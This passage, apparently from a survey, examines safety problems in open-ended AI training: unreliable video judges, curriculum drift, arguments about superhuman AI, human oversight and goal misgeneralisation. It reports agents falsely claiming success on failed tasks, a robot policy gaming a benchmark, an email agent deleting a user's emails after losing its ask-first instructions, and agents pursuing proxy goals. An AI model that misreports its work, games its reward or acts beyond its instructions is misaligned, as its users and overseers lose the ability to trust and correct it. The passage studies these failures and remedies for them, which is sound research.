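Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of one model, Gemma, and found that it tended to judge doubtful cases as successes. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. Gemma's reasoning included the claim that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl, but the bowl was empty. The researchers read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, so this is weaker evidence than the scores. Gemma's reasoning was longer for its wrong answers than for its right ones, so more reasoning did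 not seem to solve the problem.

A judge's score also depends heavily on the test. Navasardyan and colleagues mention an earlier project that scored GPT-4o at 0.89 on one set of robot recordings, then used it to judge videos from a learned world model. GPT-4o averaged 0.69 on FailBench. A developer who relied on the 0.89 figure would have greatly underestimated GPT-4o's errors on other recordings. Neither figure measures how well it judges generated videos.

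Judges of web agents have had similar problems. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested judges on 1,302 recordings, and according to *AgentHorizon* (2026), every judge had a precision below 70%. This means that more than 30% of the attempts each judge accepted had actually failed, which is close to the rate in the worked example. *AgentRewardBench* warned that an agent fine-tuned on attempts filtered this way would learn incorrect behaviour.

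More recent results vary a lot between judges. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with people's on 128 recordings of a phone agent. The judge was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69, so it had no strong bias either way. A second judge was too lenient on 188 criteria.

A judge can also correctly mark an attempt as successful but miss bad behaviour along the way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a finding that judges noticed only 45% of the defects in attempts whose final answer was correct. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a robot policy outscored its rivals by slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench, because the target object happened to be in the way. Rewarding such an attempt reinforces lowering the arm regardless of where the object is.

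### Drift and shared blind spots

SIMA 2's task setter can use the judge's scores to decide what the agent should practise, so the judge's mistakes can also distort the curriculum. If the judge wrongly accepts attempts at crafting, the task setter may treat crafting as mastered and stop proposing it. If the judge can't recognise success at another skill, the scores for that skill stay low, and the task setter may eventually drop it because it is instructed to propose achievable tasks. Either way, the curriculum could drift towards tasks that are easy to judge from a video, such as "go to the red mushroom", and away from tasks that are harder to judge that way, such as "don't take more wood than the village can spare".

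OMNI-EPIC provides the closest evidence on how errors in judging success could change the tasks a model sets. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out pushing. Faldor and colleagues reasonably present this as the curriculum adapting to the robot's abilities, but the system would react the same way if the robot had succeeded and the success check had missed it. Nobody seems to have measured how much such errors change the tasks over a long run.

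A further risk is that SIMA 2's task setter, agent and judge may share the same mistakes, because all three are Gemini models. Suppose Gemini tends to mistake a stone fire pit for a well. The task setter generates the task "go to the well", the agent walks to the fire pit, and the judge accepts the attempt. The agent then learns the wrong meaning of "well", and nothing in the loop can correct it.

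The evidence on whether related models share such errors is mixed. For each pair of judges, Navasardyan and colleagues measured the errors both made as a share of the errors either made. This overlap averaged 0.28. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.46 among three sizes of the Qwen3-VL model, but was only 0.27 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma, both made by Google. *iOSWorld* found no sign that judges favour agents from their own model family, but two models can misread a picture in the same way without favouring each other.

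### Remedies

The most reliable remedy is to check the state of the world directly wherever possible. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, scores the final state of the files and applications because failed agents often stop at a screen that looks right but is incomplete. Agents' own claims of success cannot replace such checks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts on a customer-service benchmark and found that agents claimed success in 13% to 79% of them, depending on the model. Agents made such claims in almost half the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks. The paper hypothesizes that the telecom rate was lower because a simulated customer could check the result independently.

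Programmed checks can wrongly reject successful attempts. In *AgentRewardBench*, rule-based checks accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful, and often rejected the others over harmless differences from the expected result. In training, rejecting a success is usually less harmful than accepting a failure, because it wastes an attempt rather than teaching the wrong behaviour. Checks can also accept accidental successes, so Google DeepMind began to require in its own tests that a success message stay on screen for several seconds and, in some tasks, that the agent stop acting once it has finished.

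When only a video is available, developers can try to improve the judge. The gains so far are small:

- **Several judges.** A majority vote of the three best models in *FailBench* scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On contact-rich assembly it reached only 0.55.
- **A closer view.** Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but spoiled 160 others.
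- **Pictures of success.** *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reports a substantial improvement when the judge also received images from an expert's attempt, though the test had only 20 images. An open-ended agent often faces tasks that nobody has done before, so such images may not exist.

People can also review a sample of the judge's verdicts. In *ROAM-Bench* (2026), human reviewers of 200 episodes agreed with one automatic check in 97.4% of the cases they could rate, and with another in 93.3%. Human verdicts can be wrong too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on whether a phone agent had succeeded 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

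Even a small review can reveal a problem with the judge. If 31% of accepted attempts are false, a random sample of 100 will usually contain between 22 and 40 false ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the attempts it judges, so rates measured on one agent don't generally apply to another. The paper proposes continued audits of random samples, but doesn't test this method on real agent evaluations with live judges. In SIMA 2's loop, every round of training produces a new version of the agent, which may fail in ways that the last sample didn't contain. Developers would therefore need to draw a new sample in each round and include attempts at the newest tasks, where true successes are rarest.

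## The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

XLand, AdA and SIMA 2 train on changing tasks because their developers chose that method. But Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, would have to be open-ended. If they are right, developers who want superhuman AI can't avoid the safety problems of open-ended systems by choosing another design.

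### Novelty and learnability

The argument defines open-endedness in terms of a system and an observer. The system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as aircraft designs, scientific papers or saved copies of an agent. The observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. The observer's loss, or prediction error, on artifact $T$ after seeing only the first $t$ artifacts is $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for this observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

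*Novelty* means that, wherever the observer stops looking, there is always a harder artifact still to come:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

*Learnability* means that an observer who has seen more of the sequence predicts any later artifact better:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

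Here $\forall$ means "for every", $\exists$ means "there is", and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. An invented loss of $1-t/T$ meets both conditions:

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 40 | Loss on artifact 80 | Loss on artifact 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The loss rises along each row, which is novelty, and falls down each column, which is learnability.

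Hughes and colleagues' definition doesn't mention whether the artifacts are interesting, leaving that to the observer's choice of loss. A research student who follows another laboratory's papers will probably try to predict the methods and ignore the font, so the methods count. The observer has to fix the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise, they could ignore the artifacts, make up a more interesting sequence and call the system open-ended on that basis.

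### Two televisions, AlphaGo and AdA

Two examples of a noisy television show why an open-ended system must be both novel and learnable. The first television displays uniform random noise. A viewer gradually learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that no pattern is harder to predict than any other, so the television isn't novel. The second occasionally switches to a new channel with its own arbitrary distribution. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the television isn't learnable.

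AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets both conditions for human experts. Its artifacts are the successive policies that training produced, which win with moves that professionals would rarely choose. People have improved by studying the program, but training kept producing policies that beat even players who had learned from earlier ones. The conditions would not hold for every observer, because someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in such a program, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it.

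AdA meets the conditions for a limited time. Its checkpoints can do more and more unfamiliar tasks, and its curriculum makes the order in which skills appear fairly easy to follow. Because its novelty levels off, Hughes and colleagues call it *finitely* open-ended, over a period of about a month. They consider it almost certain that AdA would no longer be open-ended with ten times as much computation. The one-month figure is a rough judgement based on AdA's published results, which show scores still rising after five weeks. Nobody has tested how well people can predict AdA's next skills.

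Language models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended to any observer who can model that dataset, because their output eventually stops surprising the observer. They may still look open-ended to people. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order will keep finding new things that make sense in light of earlier articles, until they begin to forget what they read.

### The premises and where they came from

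The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superhuman intelligence must produce knowledge that is new to humans.
2. To keep doing so it needs continued experience. It has to try things, see what happens, and take account of what it has already produced and what its observers already know.
3. A dataset collected in advance is unlikely to supply this, because people seldom keep neat records of how ideas develop.
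4. A superhuman intelligence must therefore be open-ended, and training on ever larger fixed datasets will not be enough to build one.

The third premise is about efficiency. Hughes and colleagues accept that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, since all the data that a finished superhuman system had trained on would be one. But they doubt that anyone could collect it beforehand. They think the fastest path resembles the scientific method, with a system that makes hypotheses, tests them against evidence and builds on the results.

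Much of this argument goes back to *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), which Clune wrote while working on POET at Uber AI Labs. The paper proposed an *AI-generating algorithm* that would learn for itself how to produce general AI. It would have three pillars: learning the network's design, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the training environments. Clune considered the third the hardest and least studied, and called POET a first step towards it.

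Clune gave two main reasons for this approach. The first was that learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems by hand, then designed the features and let software learn how to combine them, and from about 2012 let neural networks learn the whole task. The second was that evolution, a simple process, produced human intelligence, though it took an enormous amount of computation.

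These reasons support a weaker conclusion than the 2024 one. Evolution shows that an open-ended process can produce intelligence, but not that such a process is necessary. Clune thought his path was more likely than hand-building to reach general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain. He also expected an AI-generating algorithm to produce a complex machine that people would not understand. Hughes and colleagues point out that an AI-generating algorithm need not be open-ended, because one built to pass a Turing test could stop once it had passed.

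### Objections to the premises

A system could be better than every human at diagnosing illness, driving and translating without discovering anything, which seems to contradict the first premise. The natural reply is that "a wide range of tasks" includes research, and being the world's best researcher requires finding new results. But this shows only that a superhuman system must make some discoveries, while the formula requires novelty without end. A system might outdo human scientists for fifty years and then reach the limit of what it can discover. It would be superhuman throughout but, like AdA, only finitely open-ended.

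The second premise looks doubtful in mathematics, where a system with fixed weights might reach new results by thinking for longer. Hughes and colleagues allow for this to some extent, accepting that people make discoveries in narrow fields by reasoning as well as by experiment, and that a language model could in principle keep recombining ideas in its context if something outside it checked the results. If proposing, checking and building on ideas all count as experience, the premise is hard to deny, but it no longer implies that a superhuman system must keep changing its weights or train on an automatic curriculum. The argument therefore doesn't prove that AI has to be built the way XLand's agents were.

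As for the third premise, limited data doesn't always mean limited output. A short program can list the consequences of a few axioms forever, and an observer who knows the axioms would need unlimited computing time to predict the whole list. But nearly all of these consequences would be dull, and picking out the interesting ones requires a sense of what people already know, which changes as they learn. The premise is therefore plausible, but it is a claim about what works well in practice, and experience could prove it wrong.

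A more serious gap in the argument is that its premises support novelty but not learnability, which open-endedness also requires. Being superhuman doesn't guarantee that people can learn from what a system produces. Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI should produce knowledge people can understand if it is to be useful and safe. This is a good reason to want learnability, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI will have it. A system that cured diseases by methods no human could follow would be superhuman without being open-ended for any human observer.

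### Since 2024

Hughes and colleagues also predicted that improvement from scaling up training on passive data alone would soon plateau. There has been no clean test of this, because developers added reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, starting with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. This method reinforces attempts that reach a correct answer. Developers later extended it to agents that use software tools, and they now generate some of the training environments automatically.

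The change fits the second premise, since these models learn from their own attempts, but it is weaker evidence for the plateau. Developers may have switched to a method that gave more improvement for the money while the old one still worked. Overall AI progress did not level off. But a fixed list of problems with known answers has the same limit as any fixed dataset, because a model that can solve them all has nothing more to learn from them.

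In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, which bear on the first premise. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems after its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computation per result.

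Some of the results are wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that it revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

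Even if many of the manuscripts fail, AI now seems able to produce a good deal of mathematics that is new to mathematicians. It is less clear that the model is open-ended. The list of 4,000 problems is long but finite, and the release doesn't show that the model could keep going or that its later results build on its earlier ones. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the problems itself, because the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, the model would also be setting its own tasks. Infobae notes that OpenAI did not answer a question from *Scientific American* about this.

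### Proofs that nobody can follow

The manuscripts also bear on whether output that people can't check still counts as learnable. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* article, Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that an OpenAI proof simplified his own work, but said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof even now. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), another summary of the article, identifies the result as a special case of the Hodge conjecture and says the proof has not yet passed verification.

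A computer-checked proof can also differ from the proof people read. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a computer-checked version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore does not establish that the proof in the paper is correct.

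Under the definition, whether such output is learnable depends on what the observer is trying to predict. A list of earlier verdicts may help the observer guess which conjectures are true even if every proof behind them is unreadable, so output that nobody can check may still be learnable. Predicting how the next proof will go, however, probably requires understanding the earlier ones. Checkable output can also be unlearnable, since a computer could verify a series of unrelated theorems, none of which helps the observer predict the next.

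Learnability in this sense is therefore a poor measure of whether people can oversee a system. It also sets no limit on how long people can take to learn. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI called the release the start of a process and said that people still need time to understand the work. An engineer who has to decide today whether to switch on a machine can't wait ten years for an explanation, as mathematicians can with a proof.

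### A definition does not restrain a machine

Hughes and colleagues draw a reassuring conclusion about safety from their definition. As artifacts become more complex, people may lose the ability to give informed guidance. A system that reached this point would no longer be learnable for people, so it would no longer be open-ended for them. On this view, making a system understandable is part of making it open-ended, so developers who want useful open-endedness have to solve this safety problem.

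This describes the system developers should want, but they could still build a different one. Suppose a system designs medicines, and chemists can explain the first hundred but not the next hundred. After the hundredth medicine, the system is no longer open-ended for the chemists, but it can still send designs to the factory.

Developers might be motivated to keep the system understandable if people had no use for results they couldn't follow. Hughes and colleagues suggest something like this when they call understanding a core problem for usefulness as well as safety. But a proof that Kim couldn't follow still made his work easier, and a company could sell a medicine that works without knowing why it does. The system might also keep learning from its own output, so that it remained open-ended with itself as the observer long after people could no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues recognise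 this possibility and say that human observers must take priority for safety purposes. Someone still has to enforce that priority, for example by halting the medicine factory whenever the chemists can no longer explain a design.

### Control against creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had already raised the difficulty of steering an open-ended system in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). They distinguish what the designers want (the *ideal objective*), what the algorithm rewards (the *explicit incentives*), and what the resulting agents pursue (the *agent incentives*). The first two are usually close in ordinary machine learning, where someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good, much as a government sets the rules of an economy without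 choosing its products. XLand's drift towards more competitive games, which none of its rules specified, shows how indirect this control is.

The argument's main example is evolution. Its explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, which would have seemed unrelated to producing beneficial intelligence if that had been the ideal objective. Humans then developed incentives of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire, which once served reproduction but now often don't. People use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

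Ecoffet and colleagues see something hopeful in this, because much of what people value, such as justice and art, comes from their ability to pursue ends other than reproduction. So it may sometimes be desirable for agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them, whereas most safety research tries to keep an agent's goals close to what its designers intended. The example is less comforting for designers, because people approve of how far humans have departed from evolution's incentive when they judge by human values. The developers of an open-ended AI would be in evolution's position, and the agents' new values might exclude the developers' own.

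Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how controllable open-ended systems are. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, but people who released cane toads in Australia to control a pest damaged the local ecology and left the pest untouched. To illustrate the trade-off between control and creativity, they imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, and may stumble on new weapons. The other decides what each scientist may study and share with the others, and probably makes little progress.

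One experiment they propose would measure part of the problem directly by running an open-ended search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies ended up with similar agents, developers could expect some control over the result by choosing the starting conditions. If the copies diverged widely, developers could predict little about the outcome even from a starting point they understood well.

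### When surprising output makes harm harder to predict

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the definition from Hughes and colleagues to argue that open-ended AI is inherently unpredictable. They assume that a higher loss means the observer gave the artifact a lower probability. The novelty condition then implies that there will always be later artifacts the observer considers less likely. They conclude that people have limited ability to foresee harmful outcomes.

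The first part follows from the definition, but only for an observer who stops learning. In the invented example above, an observer who has seen 39 artifacts has a loss of 0.025 on the 40th, and one who has seen 159 has a loss of 0.006 on the 160th. Artifacts further in the future are harder to predict, by smaller and smaller amounts, while the next artifact keeps getting easier. A different loss function could meet both conditions and make the next artifact harder every time. So the definition alone doesn't determine whether observers who keep learning will fall behind.

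The step from surprising artifacts to surprising harm needs a further assumption. A person playing a strong chess engine can't predict its next move but can confidently predict that it will win. Sheth and colleagues themselves treat harm as a separate quantity, $h(A)$, which depends on the artifact $A$. In that case, uncertainty about the harm can never exceed uncertainty about the artifact:

$$H(h(A))\le H(A)$$

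$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Uncertainty about harm therefore can't exceed uncertainty about the artifact, but it can be much lower. Suppose a system will propose one of 1,000 equally likely molecules, 1% of which are toxic. The uncertainty is about 10 bits for which molecule it will propose and 0.08 bits for whether that molecule is toxic. With a million equally likely molecules and the same 1% toxic, uncertainty about the molecule doubles to about 20 bits, while uncertainty about its toxicity stays the same.

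Predicting the harm requires knowing that 1% of the molecules are toxic. If the new molecules belong to an unfamiliar class, chemists may not know what share is toxic, and their uncertainty about harm then rises with the novelty. The chess prediction depends on similar knowledge. People know the engine's goal and have seen it win many times, and it can only make legal moves. With an open-ended agent, they may not know the learned goal, past results may come from different tasks, and the agent may have gained new ways to act.

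Even a well-founded prediction can fail in unusual situations. Superhuman Go programs beat professionals, but Hughes and colleagues mention that researchers have found strategies that defeat such programs and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. A predictable result can also be a bad one, such as losing to a strong chess engine. If developers knew that an agent's goal conflicted with theirs, they could foresee harm without being able to predict any of the agent's actions.

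Sheth and colleagues' argument is strongest for agents whose goals nobody knows and whose abilities keep growing. They contrast open-ended AI with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for prediction. XLand and AdA fall in between, because each task has an exact reward formula but the mix of tasks keeps changing.

One of their examples involves no novelty. A software agent called OpenClaw had instructions to ask before acting, but lost them when it condensed its memory to save space. It then began deleting its user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Deleting emails is ordinary for an email agent. The harm came from the lost instructions, so a system that never produced anything new could have failed the same way.

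### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended AI faces a trilemma, in which improving any two of safety, novelty and speed (the rate at which the system produces artifacts) necessarily makes the third worse. Their evidence is the growth of OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while its public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library.

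This shows that safety can fall behind when a system grows quickly, but not that it has to. The trade-off is strict only when developers are already getting as much safety, speed and novelty as current methods allow, and better tools can raise that limit. If OpenAI produced a Lean proof for every manuscript, it could catch more errors without making the results less novel, and faster proof-checking software could keep the delay short. The weaker claim that no design can maximise all three at once is easier to accept, and it still supports the paper's advice that developers should decide openly how much risk to take for speed or novelty, and accept less risk in medicine than in computer games.

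Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to develop cooperation and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination seen in controlled experiments may not last in long, loosely supervised runs, and that agents can also coordinate on something harmful. Other researchers value open-ended methods as a safety tool, because a search for endless variety can find inputs that make other models fail. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit, but say the same creativity can produce failures nobody has tested for. Both replies are sensible, though neither establishes how likely the failures are.

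The third view is that safety measures for open-ended systems will either fail or restrict the systems so much that their benefits disappear. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early study of the risks, not broad limits on development. This answers the worry about too much restriction but leaves open whether any restriction would work. If none does, early study would still be useful, mainly because it could persuade developers not to deploy the system.

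## How agents learn the wrong goal, and when varied worlds prevent it

Training an agent in varied worlds helps it learn the intended goal only if those worlds include situations where that goal and other goals the agent might learn require different behaviour, and if the agent meets those situations often enough. The first experiments on goal misgeneralisation trained agents in thousands of generated worlds, and the agents still learned the wrong goal.

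### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an arcade-style game with software-generated levels, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* modified the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, next to a wall. When the coin was moved to random places after training, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

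Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident on the way, which makes the failure look milder than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

The agent could have learned to run right or to find the wall. The researchers tested which by making the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. However, its value estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So the part of the agent that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had learned different wrong goals.

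Other games in the same paper produced other proxies:

- An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had trained where keys were scarce and chests plentiful went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although only opened chests earned reward and half the keys were now useless.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

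Running right is easier to learn than recognising a coin, and an agent finds keys more often than it opens chests. The paper expects proxies like these to be common. It also lists varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that has seen too few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves and fails altogether in a new level. If the coin is always at the end of the level, more variety therefore makes the agent better at reaching the end, whether or not the coin is there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about agents that plan. If the agent's idea of what is rewarding is wrong, a better model of the world may only make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

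Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent go for it far more often, and a larger share helped further. The maze agent was harder to correct. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### A partner that was always right

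The researchers built those games to produce the failure. The agent that follows its partner through the coloured spheres is better evidence that the problem arises in ordinary work, because Shah and colleagues found it in an existing project. Its training did vary the partner somewhat. The expert sometimes dropped out partway through an episode, and the agent learned to follow it while it was present and to remember the order afterwards. But no partner in training misled the agent, as the "anti-expert" later did. The team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn to be selective about whom to copy.

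A simpler game shows that an agent can have all the information it needs and still learn the wrong goal. In Monster Gridworld, the agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earn no points, but they destroy a monster on contact. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. It had been rewarded in training for apples and never for shields, but preferring shields had reduced its reward only slightly. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

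Both fixes worked, or might work, because somebody knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many features of the world fixed. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the pandemic, that learns to book restaurants rather than follow its user's preferences. When the pandemic comes, it tries to talk her out of a video call. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data. They also say that their examples give little information about how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice, since many were designed to show it. They would like researchers to estimate what fraction of the features fixed in training cause goal misgeneralisation when those features change.

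### Why a few counterexamples may not be enough

Suppose the purple-sphere agent trains in worlds where the other player usually leads the way to the sphere, but in a fraction $a$ of them goes to the yellow cube instead. We call this fraction of worlds *separating levels*, because looking for the sphere and following the player have different results there. We scale the return so that the best possible result in every world is 1. An agent that only follows the other player then earns 1 in the ordinary worlds and 0 in the separating levels. Its average return is $1-a$, so its average loss is $a$.

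No real training run finds a perfect policy. If training can stop at any policy whose average loss is at most $e$, it can stop at the follower whenever $a\le e$.

Developers could instead judge a policy by the world where it falls furthest short. The regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The follower's regret is 1 on every separating level, however rare these levels are, while an agent that looks for the sphere has a regret of 0 everywhere. The table compares the two approaches when each tolerates an error of 0.01:

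| Share of separating levels | Follower's average loss | Follower's worst regret | Can average-return training keep the follower? | Can minimax-regret training keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | No | No |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 | Yes | No |
| None can exist | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their setup, separating levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and on each of these levels some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal loses more than $C$ of the true return. Their first theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training pursues the proxy in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ there. With $\beta=0.9$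 and $C=0.8$, the loss is more than 0.72 out of 1.

Their second theorem is that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment. This holds because regret on any mix of levels can't exceed regret on the worst level, and an agent that can see which level it is in can act optimally in each, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.

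The first theorem shows only that the bad policy is acceptable to training, not that training will find it. The second is a guarantee, but it rests on several assumptions:

- The deployment levels are among those that training could have chosen.
- The reward is correct on them.
- The agent can observe the whole level.
- The process that picks levels finds the worst one. If it falls somewhat short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

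A search for high-regret worlds would expose any habit that does badly in a world the search can reach. Developers don't have to know the proxy in advance, as they would to catch followers with a purpose-built control policy.

The measure has to be regret, though, rather than a low score. If the sphere is sealed behind a wall in just one world, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so the follower ties with the agent that looks for the sphere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case return can produce goal misgeneralisation for this reason. The sealed world adds no regret, because no policy could have done better in it.

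### How PAIRED searches for high regret

To use this idea, software has to find the levels where regret is high. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the general approach and a method called PAIRED. In *unsupervised environment design*, developers leave some features of the environment open, such as the positions of walls, and software sets them in response to the agent. PAIRED trains three networks together. The *protagonist* is the agent the developers want, the *antagonist* is a second agent used for comparison, and the *adversary* builds the levels. One round works as follows:

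1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then one obstacle at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

Some invented mazes show what the adversary gains from each:

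| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short path with one turn | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long winding path | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If agents earn more reward for solving a maze quickly, the adversary earns the most by building the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist can solve it, the adversary has to build a harder one, so a curriculum develops without the hand-picked score limits that POET needed. Placing obstacles at random rarely produces anything like a maze, and an adversary rewarded only for the agent's failures tends to wall off the goal.

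Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the purely hostile adversary and 0% for those trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the three networks reach an equilibrium, with the adversary and antagonist jointly doing as well as they can, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy. They acknowledge that training several networks against one another may never reach an equilibrium.

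These tests measured how well agents could find an unambiguous goal. When agents must learn what the goal is, the antagonist could be a weak point. Suppose both agents have learned to follow the other player. When that player walks to the yellow cube, both agents earn 0, so the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary gets no reward for building such a world again. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the antagonist to play as well as possible, but two similar networks trained on the same levels could easily learn the same habit.

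### Three games with a mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether regret-based training prevents goal misgeneralisation in practice. A mouse moves through generated mazes of 13 by 13 squares, and the researchers control how many levels separate the true goal from a known proxy:

| Game | Ordinary level | Separating level | Share of separating levels that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
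| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The last column is for *domain randomisation*, the standard method of training on levels drawn at random from a fixed mix. Below these shares, the mouse still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on separating ones. Two of these games needed about five times CoinRun's 2%, so 2% is not a safe rule of thumb.

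The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritised level replay samples random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent only on the stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to stored levels and keeps the altered copies if their regret is high. The researchers estimated regret in two ways for each method. The practical estimate was the agent's best return so far on a level minus its current average return. The "oracle" estimate replaced the agent's best return with the best possible return, which a separate algorithm calculated. This is feasible only in a simple game.

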